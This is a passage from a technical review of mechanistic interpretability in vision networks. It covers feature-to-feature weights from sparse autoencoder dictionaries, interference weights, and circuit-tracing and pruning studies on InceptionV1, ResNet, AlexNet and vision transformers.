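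Peng and colleagues tested only text models, but their theory and the manifold account differ on what should happen to curve features in mixed3b as dictionaries get larger. If the features are atomic, larger dictionaries should keep the existing ones at the same angles. If they are slices of a continuous loop, larger dictionaries should divide the loop more finely, so the angles should shift from one size to the next. Gorton's published dictionaries for the 5×5 branch are all the same size, so we can't tell from them which happens.

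## Tracing connections between dictionary features

To show how a network builds a car detector, researchers need both the dictionary features and the connections between the features of one layer and those of the next. The network's weights connect neurons, but researchers who have a dictionary for each of the two layers can convert these weights into weights between features.

### The weight between two features

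The conversion uses the autoencoder's decoder direction $\mathbf d_m$ as the writing direction of feature $m$, and the corresponding encoder row $\mathbf e_m$ as its reading direction.

The first step is to rewrite the earlier layer's activations in terms of its dictionary. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, did this for the language model GPT-2, with an error term $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In a convolutional layer, the activations at offset $p$ from position $x$ are

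$$\mathbf a(x+p)=\mathbf b_d+\sum_m f_m(x+p)\,\mathbf d_m+\boldsymbol\varepsilon(x+p)$$

The convolution multiplies this by $W(p)$, the table of weights from every earlier neuron to every later neuron at that offset. Feature $n$ in the later layer then combines the results using its reading direction. If we ignore the later layer's ReLU and collect the constants into $b$, the total for feature $n$ is

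$$t_n(x)=\sum_p\sum_m\big[\mathbf e_n^{\top}W(p)\,\mathbf d_m\big]f_m(x+p)+\sum_p\mathbf e_n^{\top}W(p)\,\boldsymbol\varepsilon(x+p)+b$$

The bracket is the feature-to-feature weight at offset $p$.

In InceptionV1, each mixed layer receives input only from the layer before it, so one earlier dictionary is enough to trace a feature's incoming connections. In GPT-2, each layer receives the summed output of all the earlier ones, so Ge, Zhu and colleagues needed a dictionary for every component that contributes to the sum.

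Each connection between dictionary features should be easier to interpret, but there are many more of them. Mixed4b and mixed4c have 512 neurons each, which makes about 260,000 pairs of neurons. With 16 dictionary entries per neuron, there are 256 times as many pairs, or about 67 million, each with a grid of up to 25 weights.

### A car and a dog in two neurons

In an example with invented numbers, two neurons represent a car feature with writing direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a dog feature with writing direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Dogs usually appear at strength 2 and cars at strength 1. A neuron in the next layer has weights of +4 from neuron 1 and −3 from neuron 2.

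| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Later neuron's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 |
| Dog | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 |
| Car and dog | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 − 6.6 = 1.4 |

Dogs activate both neurons more than cars do, so a researcher who looked at the strongest dataset examples would label both as dog neurons. The later neuron would then seem to compare two kinds of dog, with one kind exciting it and the other inhibiting it. The feature weights give a different account:

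$$w_{\text{car}}=4(0.8)-3(0.6)=1.4,\qquad w_{\text{dog}}=4(0.6)-3(0.8)=0$$

The later neuron detects cars but does not respond to dogs, because its negative weight from neuron 2 cancels the part of neuron 1's activity that comes from dogs. A researcher would hope to find the same pattern in mixed4d, where the car feature is spread over dog neurons.

The example also shows why a feature's two directions can differ. The car's strength, solved from the two activations, is $(0.8x_1-0.6x_2)/0.28$, so its reading direction is about $(2.86,-2.14)$. A car raises the activity of neuron 2, but reading the car's strength means subtracting a multiple of that activity, because a dog raises it more. An SAE that uses the same direction for both purposes would read a dog at strength 2 as a car at strength 1.92. The overlap is smaller in real layers, because they have hundreds of neurons to spread features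 over.

### Where the weight is only approximate

The formula for $t_n$ leaves out the later layer's ReLU. An SAE normally reads a layer's activations after the ReLU has set the negative totals to zero, and whether neuron $k$ is at zero depends on everything else in the image. On one particular image, however, each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or blocks it. If $G$ is a table that keeps the active neurons and deletes the others, then

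$$w^{\text{image}}_{nm}(p)=\mathbf e_n^{\top}G(x)\,W(p)\,\mathbf d_m$$

is exact for that image, apart from the SAE's error. It is also the gradient of the later feature's total with respect to the earlier feature's strength, so standard software can compute it. The cost is that the connection now varies from image to image.

InceptionV1's bottlenecks contain a further ReLU, which needs its own table. Max pooling is another complication because it passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood. A wheel feature might affect a car feature from the left of the neighbourhood in one photograph and from the right in another, so no single offset describes the connection. *Visualizing Weights* suggests several ways to handle such cases for neurons. Researchers can look for the largest gradient that any input could produce between two neurons, take the gradient on one example, or collect gradients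 over many examples and sort them into a few typical cases.

Better calculus doesn't remove the error term $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, which is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This part still reaches the next layer, and it has no label. Even a small error can matter if it lies along a direction to which the later feature is highly sensitive.

### Interference weights

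Even with perfect dictionaries and no ReLUs, some feature-to-feature weights would be meaningless. In the example, two neurons held only two features, so the later neuron could respond to one and ignore the other. Suppose flowers are a third feature, with writing direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. Their weight to the car detector is

$$w_{\text{flower}}=4(0.71)-3(0.71)=0.71$$

This is half the weight from cars, although flowers have nothing to do with cars. Training can't remove it without damaging something else, because with two neurons, the only weights that give exactly zero for both dogs and flowers are zero and zero, which would also give zero for cars.

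The flower weight need not make the car detector respond to a flower alone. If the detector's constant is −0.8, a car at strength 1 gives an output of 0.6, while a flower at strength 1 gives 0.71 − 0.8 = −0.09, which the ReLU turns into zero. The flower weight then affects the output only when a flower and a car fall in the same window. But a researcher who listed the detector's inputs by weight would find flowers near the top.

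Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In their simplest model, 100 features share 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights were similar in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated them.

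InceptionV1's bottlenecks should make interference common. A dictionary with eight entries per neuron would have 2,048 features for mixed3a, all of which would have to pass through a 32-channel bottleneck to reach the 5×5 convolution of mixed3b. Two unrelated directions in 32 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, either positive or negative. A later feature that responds to one of them will therefore usually be affected slightly by the other. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in InceptionV1.

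The best measurements of these connections come from a language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million weights between text fragments, positions, dictionary features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" to an output pushed the model towards predicting "utions" as the next fragment. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight made predictions worse whenever it affected them.

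Their results give mixed support for simplifying a circuit by deleting such weights. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Choosing weights by their effect worked far better than choosing them by size. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample helped the model on average, if only slightly. Counting only weights whose benefit was statistically clear still leaves tens of millions of helpful weights for a single layer. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the solution is to find better features, rather than a better way to choose which weights to delete.

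### Ways around interference

One remedy is to measure connections on real images. The contribution of feature $m$ to feature $n$ is the weight times the earlier feature's strength, $w_{nm}(p)\,f_m(x+p)$, and researchers can choose to count it only where feature $n$ is active. This excludes flowers from the car detector's inputs, because the detector is off whenever a flower appears alone. Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding interference was the main reason they began to draw attribution graphs, which show the connections that matter for one input. But a graph for one photograph of a car doesn't establish how the network detects cars in general, and an average over many photographs depends on which ones the researcher chose.

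Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several layers at once, so that a feature that persists through the network appears once instead of once per layer (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would produce 13 features connected by many arrows, most of which only link a feature to itself in a later layer, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three features and two arrows. Crosscoders would suit InceptionV1, where Bozoukov found very similar features in mixed4b and mixed4c. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that training one dictionary across parallel branches, as Gorton did for all of mixed3b, is the same idea.

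Crosscoders mainly remove duplicate features, though, and different features can still overlap and interfere. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler diagram probably differs from the steps the model takes, and they left results on circuits for later work.

The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* proposes a third method, which builds sparse connections into the training. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In this version, each feature may depend on only a few earlier ones and all its other weights are exactly zero, so nobody has to pick a cutoff. But the method may find a sparse circuit that does the same job as the network in a different way. Turner, Wu and Batson make a similar point about networks trained to have few non-zero weights. A later study of such networks found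 that small, readable circuits could misrepresent the computation.

### Animals in InceptionV1

Bozoukov traced a circuit through three layers of InceptionV1, using dictionaries trained on the full output of each layer. Two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, connect to a mixed4c feature for animal faces. The animal-face feature connects to three mixed4d features, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

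To trace a feature's connections, Bozoukov finds the activation vector (the list of all the layer's activations at one image position) most related to that feature and sets it to zero. Bozoukov then finds the activation vector in the following layer that changes the most, and the dictionary feature whose direction is most similar to that vector. This method runs the real network instead of using feature-to-feature weights, so it accounts for every ReLU, bottleneck and pooling step.

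However, zeroing the whole vector removes every feature active at that position, which can be as many as 32. This could explain the link from faces to legs. A face is not part of a leg, so it's unclear why a leg feature would be built from a face feature. If the deleted vector also contained information about the animal's legs or fur, the leg features would have changed whether or not they use the face feature. Zeroing only the face feature would have tested whether they do.

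The matching step has a similar weakness. It always returns the most similar dictionary feature, even if none is close, and Bozoukov doesn't report how similar the matches were, how much the activations changed, or what happens when the procedure starts from an unrelated feature. The label of the middle feature is also uncertain. Bozoukov calls it a detector for animal faces in the circuit diagram's caption, but a detector for animals near the bottom of the image in the main text. About 40% of the feature's norm lies on the 5×5 branch, which supports Bozoukov's main argument that this branch specializes in animals but provides little evidence about whether the diagram's arrows are right.

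The first step of the circuit is more believable than the second because it matches earlier work on neurons. Olah and colleagues also found separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that join in mixed4c. Their grids of weights showed where each head had to be, but Bozoukov gives no such grids. One circuit without scores or controls is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but it doesn't yet show that dictionary features reveal composition better than neurons do.

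Bozoukov also reports that Gorton found a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b, the last two mixed layers, citing Gorton's 2024 blog post *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*. When citing the post, Bozoukov doesn't say which features the circuit connects or how Gorton measured the connection.

Any circuit between those layers would probably contain less information about how parts are arranged. *Visualizing Weights* reports that in networks that average over all positions after the last convolution, as InceptionV1 does, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands, varying from top to bottom but hardly from left to right. A feature-to-feature weight is a weighted sum of neuron weights, so it would have the same bands. It could still represent windows above wheels, but it couldn't easily represent a dog's snout to the left of its ears.

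### Suppressing aircraft parts

The step from the final features to the class scores is easier to test because little of the network lies between them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tests this step in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. Sharma trained the network to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, reaching 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an SAE with 8,192 entries on its last feature layer.

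Sharma tested eight features that respond mainly to landing gear, fuselage windows, cockpits, the areas around wings and engines, the struts between a biplane's wings, and the fairings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most, and either blurred part of the photograph or set the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives the average fall in the score of the correct class and the share of predictions that changed.

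| Change | Fall in score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 patches around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3×3 patches at random | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

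The features clearly mark areas that matter to the classifier, but removing any one of them has almost no effect. Removing the most influential one, which marks the wing and engine area of a Boeing 747, lowered the score by only 0.237. Sharma concludes that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many features and positions.

That seems right, although the comparison exaggerates the gap. Blurring the landing gear changes every feature that responds to that region, whereas suppression removes only one. The network also averages over 49 positions before it computes the scores, which greatly reduces the effect of a change at one position. The random control is also weak, because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive in any given photograph, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Removing a random active feature would have been a better control. Sharma suggests removing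 groups of related features, which would show whether the others were compensating for the missing one.

The features are also less like reusable parts than their names suggest. For three of the eight, all 50 top patches came from one family of aircraft. One of these three responds mostly to rear landing gear, but only on the Boeing 737, and sometimes to the engines. In a layer this close to the output, a "landing gear" feature may already be partly a "Boeing 737" feature. The study covers only one layer, so it can't show whether the network built that feature from separate features for wheels and struts.

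### Feature circuits in vision transformers

The most complete feature circuits for images come from a different kind of network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, keeps a list of numbers for each patch, and adds to those lists at every layer. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three such networks in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They measured the connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ on real images, as

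$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the class in question and $u'$ is the median strength of the earlier feature over the dataset. The product estimates how much $u$ raised the score through $d$. To build a circuit, they picked the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer most strongly connected to those, and so on back to the start.

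They then kept only the circuit and measured how much of the class score survived, averaged over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They did the same with circuits made of neurons:

| Network | Neuron circuits | Feature circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (trained on labels) | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

This is the most direct comparison between neurons and dictionary features so far, and features perform much better. Part of the difference comes from sparsity. Only a few features are active at once, so a circuit with a fixed number of features covers more of the layer's activity than one with the same number of neurons. This helps a person reading the circuit, but it doesn't mean that every connection is correct. In the ViT, when Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers lost 54.5%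 of their activity on average, compared with 35.6% in randomly chosen circuits.

Some of the circuits resemble those in InceptionV1. In the ViT, colour contrast features feed a line detector, which feeds a curve detector, and the line and curve detectors together feed a detector for the upper half of a round shape. A "freight car" feature near the end of the network receives input from features for a container, a wheel and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet, so the network learned to use it as evidence of a freight car.

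Kim and colleagues tested this by removing the graffiti feature and misleading features for six other classes. They measured how well the class scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs that showed only the misleading cue. This separation improved from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The circuits had therefore identified features that the network used.

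The freight car circuit seems to be the closest counterpart to the car circuit that anyone has found with dictionary features, but it doesn't show how the parts are arranged. Kim and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patches of an image to keep the circuits small, so their result shows that a wheel contributed to detecting the freight car, but not that the wheel had to be underneath.

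### The car circuit, still untraced

No published study appears to have retraced InceptionV1's car circuit with dictionary features. Bozoukov has already trained the necessary dictionaries, for every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, and the calculation is short. A researcher could use the expanded weights to compute the grids from the window, wheel and car body features in mixed4b to a car feature in mixed4c, then check whether they look like the grids for the neurons.

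The step into mixed4d would be more informative, because reading the neurons' weights failed there. Neuron 4c:447 has strong weights to several dog neurons. If superposition is the explanation, the mixed4d dictionary should contain a car feature spread over those neurons. Neuron 4c:447 should have a strong weight to that feature and weights close to zero to the dog features. If its weights to the dog features were also strong, the network might be treating cars as weak evidence for dogs, the weights might be interference, or the dictionary might have divided the layer badly. In that last case, a second dictionary trained from a different seed might give a different answer. Comparing the weights with the features' contributions on photographs of cars would help identify interference, because an interference weight should seldom affect whether the dog feature is active.

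## Removing and isolating pieces of the network: does the circuit do the work?

Weights and attributions can suggest which neurons a car detector uses, but researchers have to alter the network to find out whether the detector depends on them. They can remove the proposed circuit and check whether the network stops recognizing cars. They can also remove everything except the circuit and check whether the car detector still works. The two tests can give different results. If a network has three separate ways of detecting wheels, removing one may change very little, even though that one works well alone. A circuit that the network needs for recognizing cars may also respond to carts when isolated, because it lacks the connections that normally prevent this.

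### Finding the car circuit from photographs

The automatic method of Rajaram and colleagues, which recovered the hand-found car circuit, starts from photographs of a concept, so nobody has to find a car neuron first. For each neuron $m$ in one layer and each neuron $n$ in the next, it computes a cross-layer attribution, averaged over $N$ photographs:

$$A_{mn}=\frac1N\sum_{x}\,|a_m(x)|\;\frac{\partial\lVert a_n(x)\rVert}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

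Here $\lVert a_n\rVert$ combines neuron $n$'s activations at all positions into one number. The gradient estimates how much that number would rise if neuron $m$ became slightly more active. Three neurons feeding a car neuron, with invented numbers, show why the method multiplies the two terms:

| Earlier neuron | Activation on car photographs | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
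| Rarely active neuron | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Road surface | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The rarely active neuron has the strongest connection and the road neuron is the most active, but the wheel neuron contributes the most.

The method then builds a circuit with a fixed number of neurons per layer, say five. In the first layer, it picks the five with the largest total attribution to the next layer. In each later layer, it picks the five that receive the most attribution from the neurons already chosen. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, reselecting the five in each layer by their attributions to the chosen neurons in the adjacent layers, until the selection stops changing. The sweeps are necessary because a neuron can have a large effect on the next layer as a whole but little effect on the neurons that matter for cars.

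Rajaram and colleagues ran this on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, using mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The 15 chosen neurons included all four from the original car circuit. Five neurons drawn at random from mixed4b would include the circuit's three part detectors there about once in 2.2 million draws, so the overlap wasn't luck. It is weaker evidence against other explanations, because almost any method that favours neurons active on cars would probably pick the wheel and window neurons.

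The other 11 neurons also respond to cars, including some in mixed4d, where Olah and colleagues had found strong weights from the car neuron to dog neurons. The car feature may therefore be less scattered in that layer than those weights suggested. But Rajaram and colleagues illustrate the neurons with the images that activate them most, which can leave out other things the neurons respond to.

They also tested whether InceptionV1 uses this circuit. They replaced the activations along its paths with activations from a picture of a banana, then measured how far the network's predictions for sports cars shifted. The shift was larger than for circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution to the car classes, or at random. This is direct evidence that the original network relies on these neurons to recognize cars. They don't report the shift for photographs of other objects, so the effect may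 not have been specific to cars.

### Cutting concepts out of CatFish

To test specificity, Rajaram and colleagues needed a network whose classes had known components. They made a dataset called CatFish, with 20 classes that each pair two of ten ImageNet categories, such as "tabby-pajama" or "sportscar-loafer". Each image contains one small photograph from both of its class's categories, placed without overlap on a plain background. They retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images. Since tabby cats appear with pajamas in one class and joysticks in another, the network can reuse one tabby detector for both.

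For each concept, they ran cross-layer attribution on 25 images that showed it twice, such as two tabbies side by side. They used only the last three layers. They then cut the connections between the circuit's first two layers as follows:

1. Run the network normally and record the activations in both layers.
2. Set the circuit's neurons in the first of these layers to zero and recompute the second.
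3. Restore the recorded activations of every neuron in the second layer that is outside the circuit.
4. Run the remaining layers.

After step 3, neurons outside the circuit behave as they would without the intervention, so any change in the answer must come through the circuit's connections.

Cutting the circuits found by attribution greatly reduced accuracy on classes containing the concept. The effect was smaller but still significant when the circuits were made of the most active neurons, and almost zero when neurons were chosen at random or by weight size. The first two methods also slightly raised accuracy on the other classes, because the network stopped misclassifying their images as classes that contained the removed concept.

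We learn more about a circuit from the mistakes the network makes without it than from the network's accuracy. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports car circuit and showed the network sportscar-loafer images, it gave roughly equal probability to every class containing a loafer, so it could still recognize the shoe but not the car. As they cut larger tabby circuits, the probability of the correct answer fell gradually, which suggests that many neurons contribute to detecting tabbies.

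The circuits for whole CatFish classes also overlapped heavily with the circuits for their two components. For example, the tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five neurons, all of which responded to tabbies. This shows the network reusing a component, but it is a simpler kind of composition than detecting a car from its parts. The two photographs can be anywhere in a CatFish image, so the network only has to detect that both are present, whereas a car's wheels must also be below its windows.

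### What follows for reading weights

Weight size was a poor guide to which connections mattered in Hamblin and colleagues' pruning experiments, and it also failed in CatFish. This failure doesn't discredit the original car circuit, because Olah and colleagues first identified a car neuron and then followed the largest weights leading to it. Rajaram and colleagues describe their comparison only as choosing the neurons with the largest weights, and don't mention a starting neuron for each concept. If there was none, the method had no way to distinguish tabbies from pajamas, and its failure is unsurprising. Weights can work well from the right starting point, since Rajaram and colleagues' own attribution method picked out the same three part detectors that Olah and colleagues had found from weights.

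Attribution gives only one number for each pair of neurons, so researchers would still have to read the weights of the chosen neurons to find out how the parts are arranged.

The retraining is another reason for caution, because it may have given each concept its own group of neurons in the last layers. That would make the concepts easier to remove than in a network that must separate 1,000 categories. CatFish has only 20 classes, and Rajaram and colleagues chose its ten concepts by hand to be very different from each other. The CatFish cuts also didn't reach the middle layers, where InceptionV1 builds its first car detectors.

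The method works on at least one network that Rajaram and colleagues didn't retrain. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone adds misleading text to the picture. The researchers used a small set of images to find a circuit that reads text, then removed it. This cut only 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on the misleading pictures from 3% to 87%. They say the method's main limitation is that it uses a fixed number of neurons per layer. If a concept needs three neurons in one layer and 20 in the next, a circuit with five in each will include irrelevant neurons and miss important ones.

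### Many circuits from one photograph

Cross-layer attribution produces one circuit for whatever its photographs have in common. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for many small circuits for a single photograph. They start from each neuron whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% across the dataset. They silence that neuron and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They keep a connection if the fall is unusually large for the layer and the images that most strongly activate the two neurons overlap by more than the average amount. They repeat the procedure from each newly added neuron until no connection qualifies. For a photograph of a scoreboard, this gave 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

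Kwon and colleagues then silenced all the neurons in a photograph's circuits and measured the class score. They compared this with silencing the same number of neurons outside the circuits or at random. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Intact | Circuits silenced | Outside neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
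| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

Silencing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random neurons. The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter, but the comparison is tilted in their favor because the method starts from the most active neurons, whereas many of the random ones were probably barely active on that photograph. Comparing the circuits with equally active neurons outside them would have been a stricter test.

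Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are complete as well as faithful, partly because silencing neurons outside them had little effect. But they silenced only as many outside neurons as there were in the circuits and left the rest of the network running. To show that the circuits are enough by themselves, they would have had to silence every neuron outside them.

They also tested individual connections in the last block of ResNet-50, by deleting the strongest first and by adding them back in the same order. Rajaram and colleagues' scores gave slightly steeper curves, which means they ranked the most important connections a little better. Deleting Kwon and colleagues' circuits caused the larger total fall.

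In one case, changing the activity of two circuits had the effects expected from their labels. ResNet-50 had misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the score for schipperke, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit for schipperke features.

The rule about overlapping images makes this method better at following one property through the network than at finding how different parts combine. In a circuit from a peacock photograph, blue tones lead to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. But a wheel neuron might respond most strongly to bicycles and a car neuron to sports cars. The images that activate them most strongly would hardly overlap, and the method could reject the connection even if the car neuron depended on the wheel neuron. The method did find a wheel circuit shared by tanks,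 minibuses and moving vans, which is good evidence that the network uses the same part for several vehicles, but how the wheel combines with other parts remains unclear.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Seeing Through Circuits* that work on vision models has so far described circuits as lists of important neurons, without modeling how information travels between them. This matters for polysemantic neurons. Silencing 4e:55 to remove its response to car fronts would also remove its response to cat faces, while cutting only its connections from car neurons might leave the response to cat faces intact. They find circuits made of connections in vision transformers, but they don't test convolutional networks.

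### Keeping only one detector's circuit

Their objection applies less to Hamblin and colleagues, who deleted individual connections in their 2022 pruning study. A kernel is the grid of weights joining one channel to another, and the aim was to find the smallest set of kernels that still reproduces a chosen detector. In the method that they used for most of the study, a kernel's score is

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\,a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

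where $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's own output at each position of an $H\times W$ grid, and $f$ is the detector's activation. The absolute value means that a kernel that strongly inhibits the detector scores as highly as one that strongly excites it. Hamblin and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring kernels and don't retrain what is left, so the surviving circuit can only do what the network could already do.

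They applied this to all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, after further training that pushed whole kernels towards zero and lowered the network's accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. With half the kernels removed, every channel's activations still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. When more were removed, the channels varied widely in how well they kept their original activations, and a few did so with only one kernel in a thousand.

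In another example, 12,864 kernels led to a channel in the third layer, and 13 of them were enough to approximate it. A circuit this small can be drawn in full, back to the pixels. The circuit mainly responded to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the optimized image for the full channel suggested something much more complicated. Correlation is a lenient measure here, since it would be perfect even if all the circuit's activations were half the correct size.

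Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to determine whether a polysemantic neuron detects one property or combines separate detectors. One channel in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the channel detects a shared property that people don't notice, any circuit that preserves the response to terriers would also preserve the response to cylinders. If it combines two detectors, pruning should be able to keep one without the other.

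Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve a channel's responses to terriers and once to preserve its responses to cylinders. As they deleted more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of image well before it lost its response to its own kind. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the terriers and cylinders into two mixed groups and pruned for each. The resulting circuits responded equally well to both groups and used mostly the same kernels, so the separation between the terrier and cylinder circuits must have come from the content of the images. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text gave the same result.

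This is strong evidence that some polysemantic neurons combine separate computations. The finding may not apply to all such neurons, because Hamblin and colleagues looked for channels whose most strongly activating images already formed distinct groups. The extra training may also have encouraged separate pathways by removing kernels.

Their next experiment shows that splitting a detector doesn't prove it is polysemantic. They drew quarter-circle arcs at many sizes and rotations and showed them to an AlexNet channel that detects concentric circles. When they pruned to preserve the response to one arc, the remaining circuit still responded to arcs of every size at that rotation, but not to arcs at other rotations. Two such circuits shared less than 10% of their kernels. The circle detector therefore splits into arcs much as the terrier channel splits into terriers and cylinders, even though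 the arcs are all parts of a circle. A car detector might split into front views and side views in the same way.

### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Hamblin and colleagues had to sort the images into groups before looking for the circuits. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use differences in the circuits to sort the images. They take the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ most strongly and, for each one, compute the contribution of every neuron $i$ in the layer below:

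$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Dreyer and colleagues study a neuron $k$ that responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes. Suppose the layer below has a fur neuron and a line neuron. A dog image might produce a contribution of 9 from the fur neuron and 1 from the line neuron, and a maze image 1 and 9, even if both images activate neuron $k$ equally. A clustering algorithm divides the 100 lists of contributions into two groups, and Dreyer and colleagues treat each group as a "virtual" neuron. They assign a new image to the group whose average list is most similar to the image's own.

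In the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons looked clearly polysemantic. One responded to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Dreyer and colleagues checked the groups by using CLIP to measure how similar the images looked. Grouping by contributions separated the images better than grouping by the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as sorting them by appearance with DINOv2.

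The improvement occurs because a layer's activations reflect everything in a photograph. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations around it also change when the photograph contains an airplane or a boat. The contributions to this neuron largely leave out such irrelevant objects.

The method has several weaknesses. Dreyer and colleagues mostly split each neuron's images into two groups, which doesn't work well for a neuron with three meanings. Photographs from the same class can also be so similar that they form one group and leave everything else in the other, as happened with lacewings. The measure of success, which relies on CLIP, can also be wrong. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the neuron may be detecting one property in both.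 Finally, the method uses only the 100 images that produce the strongest responses, so it can miss a meaning that produces weaker ones.

Because the split neurons aren't part of the network, nobody can silence one half or optimize an image for it. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve this by building real channels. In ResNet-50, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. They divide its incoming weights into those that mainly matter for clocks ($W_1$), those that mainly matter for cauliflowers ($W_2$) and the rest ($W_s$). One new channel receives $W_1+W_s$ and another receives $W_2+W_s$. Since this counts the shared weights twice, a third channel subtracts them once:

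$$(W_1+W_s)+(W_2+W_s)-W_s=W_1+W_2+W_s$$

The three channels together reproduce the original exactly, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the polysemantic channels that Hesse and colleagues identified in that layer, the new channels responded on average to their own class at 114% and 125% of the original activation, and to the other class at −9% and −21%. However, the method needs a class label for each meaning, and many object parts have none.

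*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It clusters the contributions with an algorithm that sets the number of groups automatically, then divides each weight among the new subunits so that the shares add up to the original. The paper compares the result with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, allowing eight units per neuron. The table includes two of the strongest autoencoders. "Coherence" measures how similar a unit's strongest images are, and "prediction" measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activations. "Accuracy" is the classification accuracy using each method's reconstruction of the layer.

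| Units | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

Researchers can therefore start from neurons and separate their mixed meanings about as well as a dictionary does, while preserving the network's function, which a dictionary only approximates.

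Splitting neurons also has disadvantages for tracing a car. Bağcı and colleagues split each neuron separately, so the same concept can appear in subunits of many neurons. If the car feature is spread over ten dog neurons in mixed4d, the method could produce ten car subunits where a good dictionary would have one car feature. The subunits also take their input from ordinary neurons, which may be polysemantic, so only one end of each connection becomes cleaner. The method currently handles only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, but larger convolutions encode the arrangement of a car's parts.

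### What a detector has to reject
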